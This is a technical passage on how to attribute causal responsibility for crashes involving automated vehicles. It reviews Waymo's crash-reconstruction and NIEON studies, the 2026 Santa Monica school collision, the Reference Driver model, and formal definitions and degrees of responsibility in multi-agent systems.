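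In its first large exercise of this kind, Waymo used its own software as the substitute. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, began with the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes without knowing who would use the results. The researchers kept drivers of light vehicles that were not towing anything, on roads that the software's map covered and that had speed limits of up to 45 mph. That left 91 drivers in 72 crashes. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's driving system, the Waymo Driver, and simulated the crash again.

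The researchers divided the drivers into 52 *initiators*, who made the first surprising move, and 39 *responders*, who had to react to it. Being an initiator or a responder does not establish who was at fault. When the records did not show which of two drivers had run a red light, the researchers treated the replaced driver as a responder.

When the Waymo Driver replaced the initiator, none of the 52 crashes happened. This is not very surprising, because initiators, by definition, did something unexpected, often illegal, and the simulations did not include failures of individual software modules. As a responder, the Waymo Driver avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and made four less severe. In the other three, a vehicle hit it from behind, much as in the original crash.

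The study can be read as a causal test of the human drivers, with Waymo's software as the reference behaviour. By that standard, the responder's driving was a but-for cause of 32 deadly crashes that someone else had started, but few people would conclude that all 32 responders drove badly. If the reference never tires or looks away, a great deal of ordinary human driving will count as a cause.

The NIEON study, which Waymo released in 2022 and the engineering society SAE published in April 2026, reverses the comparison by putting the reference in place of the Waymo Driver. Scanlon and colleagues first removed the three rear-end strikes, since nothing the front car did would have helped. Of the remaining 36 responder cases, the Waymo Driver had avoided 20 without an urgent manoeuvre, which left 16 conflicts.

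| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo Driver | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Collisions remaining | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction in serious injury risk | 93% | 84% |

All six of NIEON's collisions involved another vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them the modelled driver had not begun to brake or steer before the impact. The Waymo Driver's four collisions occurred in these same six scenarios, so with NIEON as the reference, the four-run test would attribute all four of those collisions to the other driver alone.

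The Waymo Driver's advantage comes from two crashes, and Waymo built the software, the reference and the simulator. The researchers handicapped their own system by giving every module an unusually long processing time. But the reconstructions mostly left out surrounding traffic, so a swerve that succeeded in simulation might have hit a third vehicle on a real road.

Over both roles, the Waymo Driver avoided 72 of the 91 crashes (79%) without urgent braking or steering. Most of its benefit therefore came from the phase in which NIEON copies it, and the comparison leaves that benefit out. The copying can also distort a result. In one of the six cases, NIEON's simulated crash carried a higher injury risk than the original because NIEON took over at the Waymo Driver's speed with no time left to slow down. The Waymo Driver had been travelling at the speed limit, and the human driver just below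 it.

### The Santa Monica crash of 23 January 2026

This feature of the model became a public issue when an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the collision. At about 8:30 in the morning, the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The car was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). It braked but hit her near its right headlight. She was crossing from the car's left, which suggests that she had almost cleared its path. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

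The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. Police said the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press's *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference matters to the child, because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If both drivers brake at 8.3 m/s², the modelled human starts braking only about a quarter of a second later than the car did.

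Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that quick reactions are only part of avoiding a crash. He argues that a careful and competent driver would have responded to the setting before the child came into view, because a child stepping out from between vehicles is an ordinary event at drop-off time and calls for extra caution in advance. He thinks Waymo's claim follows the same approach as NIEON, which measures the response to a visible child but does not consider whether the car should already have been going more slowly.

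The objection follows from the model's design. "The same situation" means that the attentive human takes over a car already doing 17 mph beside a line of stopped vehicles outside a school. If that speed was a mistake, the comparison cannot reveal it, because the attentive human starts at the same speed. Scanlon and colleagues had cautioned that a NIEON comparison evaluates only the response once a conflict has emerged, but Waymo's post about the crash did not include that caution.

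A rough calculation from Waymo's figures suggests that if the car had still been doing 15 mph, the limit that had applied 12 m earlier, and had started braking at the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. The Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, and the same constant braking would stop a car travelling at √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph in the same distance. Measured against a 15 mph reference, the Waymo's speed was therefore a but-for cause of the collision.

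The answer changes again if the driver has human reflexes. If Waymo's modelled human had been driving at 15 mph and had begun braking at the same point as before, the impact would have been at √(15² − (17² − 14²)) ≈ 11.5 mph. To stop in time, that driver would have had to approach no faster than about 10 mph. So even a careful human might have hit the girl, depending on how slowly careful people drive past a school queue. Koopman gives no figure for that speed. He shows that Waymo's comparison is incomplete, not that the car drove carelessly, though he plainly suspects that it did.

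The car was travelling at 17 mph, well below the posted limit. It may have been driving cautiously or just picking up speed after a turn. Axios' *Robot vs. human* reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called on Waymo to release video that would show what the child was doing before she emerged.

That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" (*ODI Resume*, 2026). The *ODI Resume* lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The investigation covers how the system is meant to behave around schools, including its adherence to speed limits, so it includes the phase that NIEON leaves out. Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion, and the NTSB's account remains preliminary.

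### The Reference Driver

A newer model might close part of this gap. In June, Waymo (2026) introduced the Reference Driver (ReD), which it developed with Delft University of Technology. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, describes the underlying research. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep its future observations close to what it expects and prefers. A driver expects and prefers not to crash, so a looming collision counts as a large surprise.

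The model repeats four steps as a scene unfolds:

1. It estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from the vehicle's apparent size and how fast that size is growing. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed, which delays the response to a distant car that has begun to brake.
2. It generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that respect the rules of the road. If the vehicle breaks a rule, for instance by crossing into the driver's lane, the model gives more weight to further rule-breaking.
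3. It checks the driver's current plan against these paths. Signs that the plan will end badly accumulate, and below a set threshold the driver carries on as before.
4. Above the threshold, it samples a limited number of new plans and selects the one with the lowest *expected free energy*. This score gets worse with collisions, thin safety margins, harsh braking or steering, leaving the lane and straying from the desired speed. It improves with observations that would reduce the driver's uncertainty.

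The model also includes physical delays, such as the 0.2 s a driver needs to move a foot between pedals. The full process determines both the response time and the choice between braking and swerving, so analysts don't have to mark the start and end of the surprising evidence. Waymo says this automation could allow tests on thousands of scenarios.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human behaviour in three situations: a car ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming car cuts across the driver's path, and a car at a junction turns right into the driver's lane without yielding. They adjusted the parameters by hand to fit the first two, then used the same values for the third. They report a close match in response timing, choice of manoeuvre and execution. The third situation is the most persuasive test because they did not tune the model to it.

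Waymo also says that ReD can model proactive avoidance, in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. This is plausible, because thin safety margins worsen a plan's score before any emergency exists, and an earlier related model dealt with hidden areas of the road. But all three published situations begin with another vehicle's sudden move, and none involves a child near a school. The researchers also programmed the relevant road rules separately for each situation, so they would have to add rules for a school street. A tester would also have to let ReD drive the approach, because if it took over only at the start of the conflict, it would start at the tested car's speed, as NIEON does.

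A model can match human data well without being careful. Waymo describes ReD as a careful and competent driver, but the experiments measure how closely it reproduces what people did. In a sudden emergency, careful driving and what people actually do may be much the same, because an attentive driver's best effort is a reasonable standard. Before the emergency, they can differ. If most people drive past schools too fast, an accurate model of them will too, so someone still has to decide what speed the standard should allow.

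Waymo has released the research code under a licence that permits non-commercial research, including benchmarking for publications, so outside researchers can check how the model behaves in scenes like the one in Santa Monica.

### One cut-in, three references

Keeping A in its own lane always prevents the 4 m crash, so the verdict depends on what replaces S. As before, A enters at 15 m/s, and the three substitutes below all brake at 6 m/s².

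| Substitute for S | Speed as A enters | Braking starts after | Gap needed | Crash at 4 m? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest physically possible response | 20 m/s | 0.3 s | 3.6 m | No | Joint |
| Attentive human who takes over from S | 20 m/s | 1.0 s | 7.1 m | Yes | Others alone |
| Careful driver who has already eased off | 18 m/s | 1.0 s | 3.8 m | No | Joint |

The first and third rows give the same verdict, the first because of the speed of S's reactions and the third because S failed to slow down when A began to drift. An engineer would therefore examine different parts of the software in each case. Slowing from 20 to 18 m/s takes one second at a gentle 2 m/s², and it would also have widened the gap by about a metre, which the table does not account for.

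The careful driver would slow down only if there was a reason to, such as A drifting towards the line for a second or more. If A swerved without warning, the careful driver would still have been doing 20 m/s, and the third row would be the same as the second. The substitute behaviour must therefore depend only on what S could have observed at the time, not on the tester's knowledge of what happened next.

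The result in the second row depends on counting the 1.0 s from A's entry into the lane. If the count starts at the first visible drift, 0.7 s earlier, the same attentive human brakes 0.3 s after A enters and narrowly avoids hitting it. NIEON's analysts face this choice when they mark the start of the surprising evidence, and at a gap of 4 m, a difference of a few tenths of a second can change the verdict.

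A tester can learn more by running the reference twice, once from the start of the conflict at S's own speed and once from several seconds earlier. If both runs avoid the crash, S's emergency response needs work. If only the run that starts earlier avoids it, the problem is how S approached the conflict. At 4 m the attentive human crashes and the careful driver does not, so the tester would look for a fault in S's anticipation.

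Starting the comparison earlier gives the tester more room to pick a convenient answer, since a reference driver that goes slowly enough will avoid almost any crash. The tester can guard against this by fixing the reference before looking at the violations and also running it through ordinary traffic. A reference that avoids every crash by crawling will be easy to spot there, because it will hold up the cars behind it and arrive late.

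## When the agents react to one another

A reference driver determines what S does in the counterfactual run, but the tester must also choose how the other agents behave. In the recording, they acted partly on what they saw S do. If S now does something else, the tester can make them repeat their recorded actions (log replay) or keep their policies and let them respond (reactive agents).

### Fixed actions and fixed policies

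Suppose A drifts towards the line for a couple of seconds and then cuts in 2 m ahead of S. S holds 20 m/s and hits A after 0.4 s. The reference is the careful driver from the previous section, who slows to 18 m/s during the last second of the drift and takes 1.0 s to react once A is in the lane. Slowing adds about a metre to the gap, so this driver has 3 m but needs 3.8 m to avoid hitting A.

If the tester fixes A's actions, the careful driver hits A too. Keeping A in its own lane prevents the crash, so the four runs give "others alone". But suppose A's policy is to abandon a lane change if the car behind starts to brake, because braking suggests that the gap is too small. If the tester fixes that policy instead, A notices the careful driver braking and stays in its lane. Replacing either car's conduct now prevents the crash, so the verdict is "joint". The recording is the same in both cases,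 because S never braked and so A's rule never applied.

Holding agents' actions fixed at their recorded values can hide real causes. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, describe a car with a distracted driver, an obstacle detector and a driving assistant. The detector signals an obstacle, the assistant brakes, and the car avoids a collision. Without the signal, the assistant would have driven on and the car would have crashed, so the detector was a but-for cause of avoiding the collision. But if we hold the assistant's braking fixed, the car avoids the collision with or without the signal, and the detector appears to have made no difference.

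*MACIE* (2025), a tool for explaining the joint behaviour of several agents, replaces one agent's actions with actions drawn from a baseline policy, lets the others respond through a learned causal model, and averages the outcome over repeated runs.

Fixing policies also has a drawback. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a clinician who can override an AI's treatment suggestions. A different suggestion might have saved the patient only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. In the 2 m cut-in, S likewise takes part of the blame for a crash that its own slowing would not have prevented.

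Simulations of sepsis treatment isolated the clinician's part in the AI's effect by keeping the AI's actions as recorded while the clinician acted as if the AI had suggested something else. Even when the clinician placed considerable trust in the AI, close to 40% of the alternative suggestions with a large total effect had a large effect through the clinician alone.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also considers changes made before the agents choose their policies, so that they may choose different ones. For example, drivers who learn that a robotaxi always yields may cut in on it more often. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the idea by letting each agent decide based on the changes it can see. Allowing for new policies is useful when a developer wants to predict how traffic will adapt to a software update. For a single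 recorded crash, it makes more sense to keep A's policy fixed, because A had already chosen it.

### Separating S's effect from the responses

A tester can't find the total effect of S's conduct by measuring its effect with everyone else's actions fixed, measuring the effect of their responses separately, and adding the two. For example, at a gap of 4 m, the careful driver avoids A without any help, but A would also have backed off.

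| Gap as A enters | S slows, A's actions fixed | S does not slow, A backs off anyway | S slows, A responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | Crash | No crash | No crash |
| 4 m | No crash | No crash | No crash |

If we count an avoided crash as 1, the separate effects at 4 m add up to 2, although the total effect is only 1. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a formula that does balance:

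total effect = effect through responses − reverse effect

We measure the effect through responses by keeping the original action and changing all later actions to what they would have been under the alternative. For the reverse effect, we start from the run with both the alternative action and the changed responses, restore only the original action, and measure how the outcome shifts.

In one simulated sepsis case, the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. The formula attributes 45.6% of this effect to the later decisions of the clinician and the AI, and the other 54.4% to the patient's condition.

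For the cut-in, the formula attributes the whole effect to A's response at both gaps. Once A stays out of the lane, restoring S's original speed changes nothing, so the reverse effect is zero. This is misleading at 4 m, where S could have avoided the crash just by slowing down. To find out whether S could have avoided the crash unaided, a tester should look at the run with A's actions fixed.

### Decision processes as causal models

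To apply the Halpern-Pearl definition to agents that keep responding to one another, a tester needs equations for their decisions. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, derive them from a standard model of agents who act over time, each with a limited view of the world. At each time step t, the model contains:

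- E(t), the state of the world, such as every vehicle's position and speed.
- O(i, t), the observation that agent i receives.
- I(i, t), agent i's *information state*, which is whatever the agent bases its decision on.
- D(i, t), the action that agent i chooses.

Each variable has an equation with its own independent noise term U:

E(t) = f(E(t−1), D(t−1), U)
O(i, t) = g(E(t), U)
I(i, t) = h(I(i, t−1), D(i, t−1), O(i, t), U)
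D(i, t) = k(I(i, t), U)

D(t−1) stands for the actions of all the agents at the previous step. The functions can differ between agents and time steps, and k encodes an agent's policy. One setting of all the noise terms is a context. (Where the process is random, several sets of equations can fit it and still disagree about a counterfactual.)

Fixing A's action replaces the last equation with A's recorded action, while fixing A's policy keeps the equation. With the policy fixed, when S slows down, the change passes through the state, A's observation and A's information state to A's action.

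### The reactive poisoner

In the earlier example about normality, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and an assassin decides not to poison it. In another version, the assassin watches the bodyguard and adds poison only if the antidote is already there. The bodyguard adds the antidote, the assassin adds the poison, and the victim survives.

Without the antidote there would have been no poison, so the antidote is not a but-for cause of survival. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition still counts it as a cause, because the victim dies if we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote. This seems wrong, since the assassin was never going to poison a cup without the antidote. Normality corrects the result, as it did in the first version, by ruling out the case where the cup contains poison but no antidote.

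Triantafyllou and colleagues devised a harder case that normality does not resolve. The bodyguard can put the antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink lacks the antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

The assassin's choice is a but-for cause of the death, because poison in the water would have been harmless. If the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard's choice is not a but-for cause. But the modified definition lets us keep the poison in the wine while moving the antidote there. The victim then survives, so the bodyguard counts as a cause of the death despite having no control over whether it happened.

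Adding normality makes the result worse. Given the assassin's aim, a run in which poison and antidote end up in the same drink is less normal than what happened. But the victim survives only in such runs, so excluding them leaves the death with no cause. A different ranking would not help if it still treats the two drinks alike, because clearing the bodyguard means excluding the run with both substances in the wine, while implicating the assassin requires keeping the run with both in the water.

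Driving tests can produce the same pattern. Suppose an adversarial car blocks whichever of two lanes S chooses, too late for S to stop, and S chooses the left. If we hold the blocker in the left lane and move S to the right, there is no crash, so the modified definition counts S's choice of lane as a cause. Because the definition lets us hold the blocker's action fixed, an adversary can make S's choice count as a cause of a crash that would have happened in either lane.

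### Two properties and a replacement definition

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose two properties that a definition of actual cause should have. In both, X is the set of actions proposed as the cause, with actual values x and alternatives x′. W is the *contingency*, a set of other actions that the tester forces to values w′.

*Counterfactual Eligibility* concerns the information behind an action. An action can be part of a cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the changed run:

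I(i, t) with X = x′ and W = w′ equals I(i, t) as recorded, for every D(i, t) in X

The but-for test violates this property when an assassin has two chances to poison a glass and uses the second only if the glass is still clean. The assassin poisons the glass at the first chance, does nothing at the second, and the victim dies. To save the victim, we must prevent both the first poisoning and the second one that would replace it, so the but-for cause consists of the early poisoning and the later decision to do nothing. It is odd to blame the death on a decision not to poison the glass. The assassin made that decision only because the glass already contained poison, which is not true in the changed run, so the later action belongs in the contingency.

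*Actual Cause-Witness Minimality* requires the cause and its contingency to be as small as possible when taken together. If X is a cause under contingency W, there must be no X′ and W′ such that

X′ ∪ W′ ⊂ X ∪ W, and X′ is a cause under contingency W′

Halpern's minimality condition covers only X, the candidate cause. In the water and wine case, the modified definition implicates the bodyguard by using the assassin's action as a contingency. The assassin's action is a cause without any contingency, so the larger combination that includes the bodyguard breaks the rule.

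Their replacement definition satisfies both properties. X = x is an actual cause of a violation under contingency W if three conditions hold:

1. X and W together form a but-for cause of the violation, with x′ and w′ as the alternatives that prevent it.
2. Every action in X has the same information state in the changed run as in the recorded run.
3. Every action in W has a different information state in the changed run.

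The tester finds a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the violation, with all other agents free to respond. The tester then sorts these actions by whether each agent's information changed. This gives the expected answers for the assassins and clears S of blame when an adversary blocks whichever lane S picks.

Under the definition, the bodyguard is not a cause because the assassin would have adapted for the worse. By the same logic, S is a cause of the 2 m crash if A would have adapted for the better by backing off.

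It also loses some of Halpern and Pearl's progress on preemption. A contingency can contain only actions, so the tester cannot hold fixed an event such as "B did not strike S". When B follows S closely and S brakes late, changing both cars' conduct prevents every collision, but changing either car's conduct alone does not. If S pays no attention to the car behind, both actions pass the information test and form a joint cause, so B is counted as a partial cause of a crash it did not contribute to.

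### The Goofspiel experiment

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how often the older definitions fail to satisfy these properties, using a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Two agents play against two opponents, and each player holds cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, the players see a prize card, then simultaneously reveal one card each. The team whose revealed cards have the higher total wins points equal to the prize. The agents followed fixed rules based on their remaining cards, the prize and whether their team was winning.

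For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers sampled 50 games that the agents failed to win, 250 in all. They searched each game for every set of up to four actions that could have changed the result. Even a simple game can have many such sets. In one five-round draw, 19 combinations of cause, alternative and contingency met their definition.

The violations were common. With six cards each, the two agents take 12 actions in a game. In at least half of these games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition placed two or more actions in causes when Counterfactual Eligibility required them to be in contingencies, and the but-for test misplaced three or more in the same way. The but-for test always satisfies minimality, but in most games the Halpern-Pearl definition produced at least four causes that violated it, usually out of 13 or more.

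When the researchers corrected the violations, the largest change in the agents' degrees of responsibility in any sampled game ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on how they calculated responsibility. These figures can exceed 100% because they add together the changes for both agents. Some methods were much less sensitive. Under Hana Chockler and Halpern's original method, correcting for minimality changed the result in only one of the 250 games.

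The experiment shows that the disagreement also arises outside contrived stories about poison. It cannot show that the older definitions are wrong, because it measures them against properties that the researchers themselves proposed. It also relied on complete knowledge of the policies and the context, which a simulator can supply for its own agents but not for recorded human drivers.

### Simultaneous moves

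The choice between actions and policies makes no difference when agents move simultaneously. If A could not see what S was choosing, a different choice by S could not have changed A's information, so A would have done the same thing. This is roughly true of two drivers who decide within a reaction time of each other.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two autonomous cars, S and A, approaching an uncontrolled junction in snow. Each brakes or drives on without knowing the other's choice, and they crash unless at least one stops. A car that brakes may still slide through the junction, with a probability of 20% for S and 60% for A.

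| S | A | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on | Drives on | 100% |
| Brakes | Drives on | 20% |
| Drives on | Brakes | 60% |
| Brakes | Brakes | 12% |

In Mu and Najib's adaptation of the NESS test, a car is responsible if some set of strategies guarantees the crash with that car's strategy included but not without it. When both cars drive on, both are responsible, because their choices together guarantee a crash and neither does alone. Mu and Najib also use the same probabilities to calculate numerical shares of responsibility.

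The all-or-nothing version works less well if S brakes, slides and hits A, which never tried to stop. The cars' choices made a crash only 20% likely, so no set of strategies guaranteed it and, under this version, neither car is responsible. A but-for test in the recorded context would take the slide as given, and its result would depend on whether A would have stopped if it had braked. The recording can't show this because A never braked, and the best available estimate is a 40% chance that it would have stopped.

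Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) point out in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* that simultaneous moves also make overdetermination more common, because several subsets of the moves made at one instant may each be enough for the outcome. Their approach identifies the smallest sufficient subsets. If S and A stop on a crossing at the same moment, it counts each stop as a cause by itself, whereas the modified Halpern-Pearl definition counts each stop as only part of a cause.

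Karimian and colleagues do not count doing nothing as an actual cause, although it can still make an agent responsible in a strategic sense. A driving test that adopted this rule would need to treat "keep driving" as an action, or it would miss every crash caused by a failure to brake.

### What strategies add

Strategy-based accounts start from what an agent or group could have achieved. A strategy specifies an action for each situation that may arise. Kerkhove and colleagues connect strategies to causes by turning a causal model into a game. Each agent moves after the agents whose decisions affect its own, and agents at the same level of this order move simultaneously.

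Their central result is that a group's conduct is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome if everyone else acted as the causal model prescribes. The group must also be the smallest that could do so, though they do not check this in their proof. The model also prescribes how the others respond to what the group does, so the theorem holds the others' policies fixed rather than their actions. In the case of the water and the wine, the assassin had such a strategy and the bodyguard did not.

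The link is weaker for causes under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. The tester must already know which variables to hold fixed, so they cannot use the game to discover the cause. The method also covers only one context at a time and assumes nothing is random.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter standard, under which an agent is responsible only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. In its example, a car and a lorry collide if the car brakes at a yellow light, regardless of what the lorry driver does, so the lorry driver is not responsible.

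This standard is too lenient for most driving tests. When A cuts in 8 m ahead, S cannot guarantee avoiding a crash, because A might also brake to a standstill. The standard would therefore clear S of blame for a crash that an ordinary attentive driver would have avoided.

Considering groups helps assign responsibility for the blocked crossing. *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks* (Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual conditions for group responsibility: the outcome occurred, the group could have prevented it, and no smaller group could have. Neither S nor A could guarantee a clear crossing alone, but together they could, so the pair is responsible.

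Gladyshev and colleagues add that the group must have known which strategy would work. Someone who knows that a safe opens with a password still can't open it without knowing the password. Similarly, S can escape a cut-in by moving into an empty lane to the left only if its sensors show that the lane is empty. Gladyshev and colleagues also extend responsibility to agents that take unnecessary risks, which suits the snowy junction, where neither car can be certain of stopping.

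### Holding other agents' decisions fixed

Testers still have no agreed rule for which of the other agents' decisions they may hold fixed. That choice can change whether a violation counts against S, as in the 2 m cut-in and the case of the adversarial car that blocks whichever lane S chooses.

| Treatment of the other agent's decision | 2 m cut-in, A backs off if S slows | Adversary blocks the lane S chooses |
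|---|---|---|
| Repeat the recorded action | S is not a cause | S is a cause |
| Keep the policy | S is a cause | S is not a cause |
| Allow either (modified Halpern-Pearl) | S is a cause | S is a cause |
| Require prevention whatever the other agent does | S is not responsible | S is not responsible |

Keeping the policy seems the best default when the other agents are simulated, because the tester has their code and can run it. It gives the more plausible answer for the adversary and avoids runs in which a car carries on as though S had not moved. For a recorded human driver, the tester has to estimate the policy, because the log records what A did when S held its speed but not what A would have done if S had slowed.

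The 2 m cut-in is harder to settle. Most drivers rely on others to make room, and a car that never gives them the chance is driving badly. But an engineer who reads "joint" may look for a way S could have avoided the crash by itself, even though slowing would have worked only with A's cooperation. A second run with A's actions fixed would show this, but that adds one simulation for each disputed violation.

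## Degrees of responsibility among several agents

When S and A have both caused a crash, a yes-or-no verdict lets the tester count it against S only in full or not at all. Suppose there are ten crashes after 8 m cut-ins, ten after 4 m cut-ins and ten blocked crossings. The raw count of violations is 30. With a 1.0 s reaction as the reference, S's conduct was a but-for cause of only the 8 m crashes, so 10 violations count against S under the but-for test. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, S's stop is also part of a cause of each blocked crossing, so 20 count against S.

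A degree of responsibility lets a violation count for a value between 0 and 1. Engineers can also use it to decide which failures to examine first, and developers can use it to correct a driving policy during training. But several measures have this name, and they produce quite different totals for the same 30 violations.

### Counting the necessary changes

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade a cause by how close the event came to depending on it. Conduct that was not a cause has degree 0. Otherwise

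degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the event depends on the conduct. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote on the winning side is already decisive and has degree 1.

In the 8 m cut-in, the crash already depends on both S's slow reaction and A's lane change, so k is 0 and both have degree 1. On the blocked crossing, S's stop matters only if A drives on. That is one change, so k is 1 and both have degree 1/2. S's total for the 30 violations is 10 × 1 + 10 × 1/2 = 15, if the 4 m crashes add nothing.

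S's degree of responsibility depends on the alternatives the model allows A. If A could only cut in at 4 m or stay in its lane, S's reaction was not a cause and has degree 0, while A has degree 1. But if the model also lets A cut in at 8 m, the tester can consider that case, where the crash would have depended on S's slow reaction. S then gets degree 1/2, even though a 1.0 s reaction could not have prevented the actual crash. Limiting A to its recorded and reference behaviour avoids this.

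The agents' degrees of responsibility do not have to add up to a fixed total. They add up to 2 for the 8 m crash, to 6 for the winning voters in the 6–5 election and to 11/6 in the 11–0 election. The total of 1 for the crossing is a coincidence. Halpern says that the degree "does not act like probability at all". A tester who knows that S has degree 1 therefore cannot infer A's degree from it.

Preemption makes the degree depend on which counterfactual runs the tester accepts. In the variant where B follows S closely, S's late reaction has degree 1 if the tester holds fixed the fact that B did not strike S first. If the tester rejects that run because B was too close to stop, the next best option is to suppose that B kept its distance, which takes one change and lowers S's degree to 1/2. B's degree is 0 in both cases.

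Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests several variants. The degree could fall faster, as 1/2ᵏ, or the modeller could give some variables more weight than others. A third variant counts how many different changes would make the agent's conduct decisive. Suppose one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3, both can split their votes, and both back the winner. The standard formula gives the smaller voter degree 1/2, and would do so even if the smaller voter had 1 vote and the larger had 1,000. The third variant gives 3/8, because only three of the eight ways to change the larger voter's votes make the smaller voter decisive.

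Baier, Klatt and colleagues (2025) make a related objection in *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety*. They grade the states of a software model instead of agents, but the objection applies to agents too. An agent that could change the outcome in just one group of three gets a higher degree than an agent that could change it in hundreds of groups of four. Halpern cites some evidence that people judge responsibility by roughly the standard formula. He also cites later work suggesting that they consider how many ways there are to make an event depend on someone.

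Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame* for agents who act without knowing the full situation. It is the agent's average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible beforehand, weighted by their probability. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10. In the earlier set of cut-ins, with gaps spread evenly from 4 m to 12 m, a slow reaction changes the outcome only for gaps between 7.1 m and 9.6 m. If S cannot tell the gap in advance, its degree of blame for reacting slowly is 2.5 / 8 ≈ 0.31, the same as the PNS for that set.

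### Dividing a violation into shares

The *Shapley value* comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Applying it to a violation involves starting with every agent showing reference behaviour, then switching them back to their recorded conduct one at a time, in random order. An agent's Shapley value is the probability that its switch brings about the violation, provided that no later switch removes it.

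Formally, let v(C) be 1 if the violation occurs when the agents in group C behave as recorded and everyone else shows reference behaviour, and 0 if it does not. With n agents, agent i's share is the sum, over every group C that leaves out i, of

|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where |C| is the number of agents in C. With only S and A, this becomes

share of S = ½ [v(S) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(S and A) − v(A)]

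The four values of v come from the recorded run and the three counterfactual runs that the basic tests require, so computing the shares requires no further simulation.

| Case | v(nobody) | v(S) | v(A) | v(S and A) | Share of S | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m cut-in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 m cut-in | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blocked crossing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
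| Violation built into the scenario | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The shares always add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody), which is 1 if reference behaviour by every agent would have prevented the violation and 0 if the violation would have happened anyway.

S's shares of the 30 violations total 5 + 0 + 5 = 10. The but-for test gave the same total, but here half of it comes from the crossings. The equal shares for the 8 m crashes and the crossings hide a difference that matters to an engineer. Correcting S's reaction time would prevent all ten crashes, while correcting its stops would leave A blocking all ten crossings. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility reflects this difference, since it is 1 for each crash and 1/2 for each crossing.

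The Shapley value also does not account for preemption, because v depends only on whether the violation occurs, not on how. With B close behind, "S is in a collision" holds whenever A cuts in and at least one of S and B departs from the reference. Of the six possible orders for switching the three cars from reference to actual behaviour, A's switch completes the collision in four, S's in one and B's in one. A therefore gets 2/3 and S and B get 1/6 each, even though B had no part in the crash that occurred. If the tester words the violation as "S collides with A", the shares of S, A and B become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the tester keeps the original wording but treats A and B as a single party, S gets 0. A team that uses Shapley shares therefore has to settle both the wording and the list of agents in advance.

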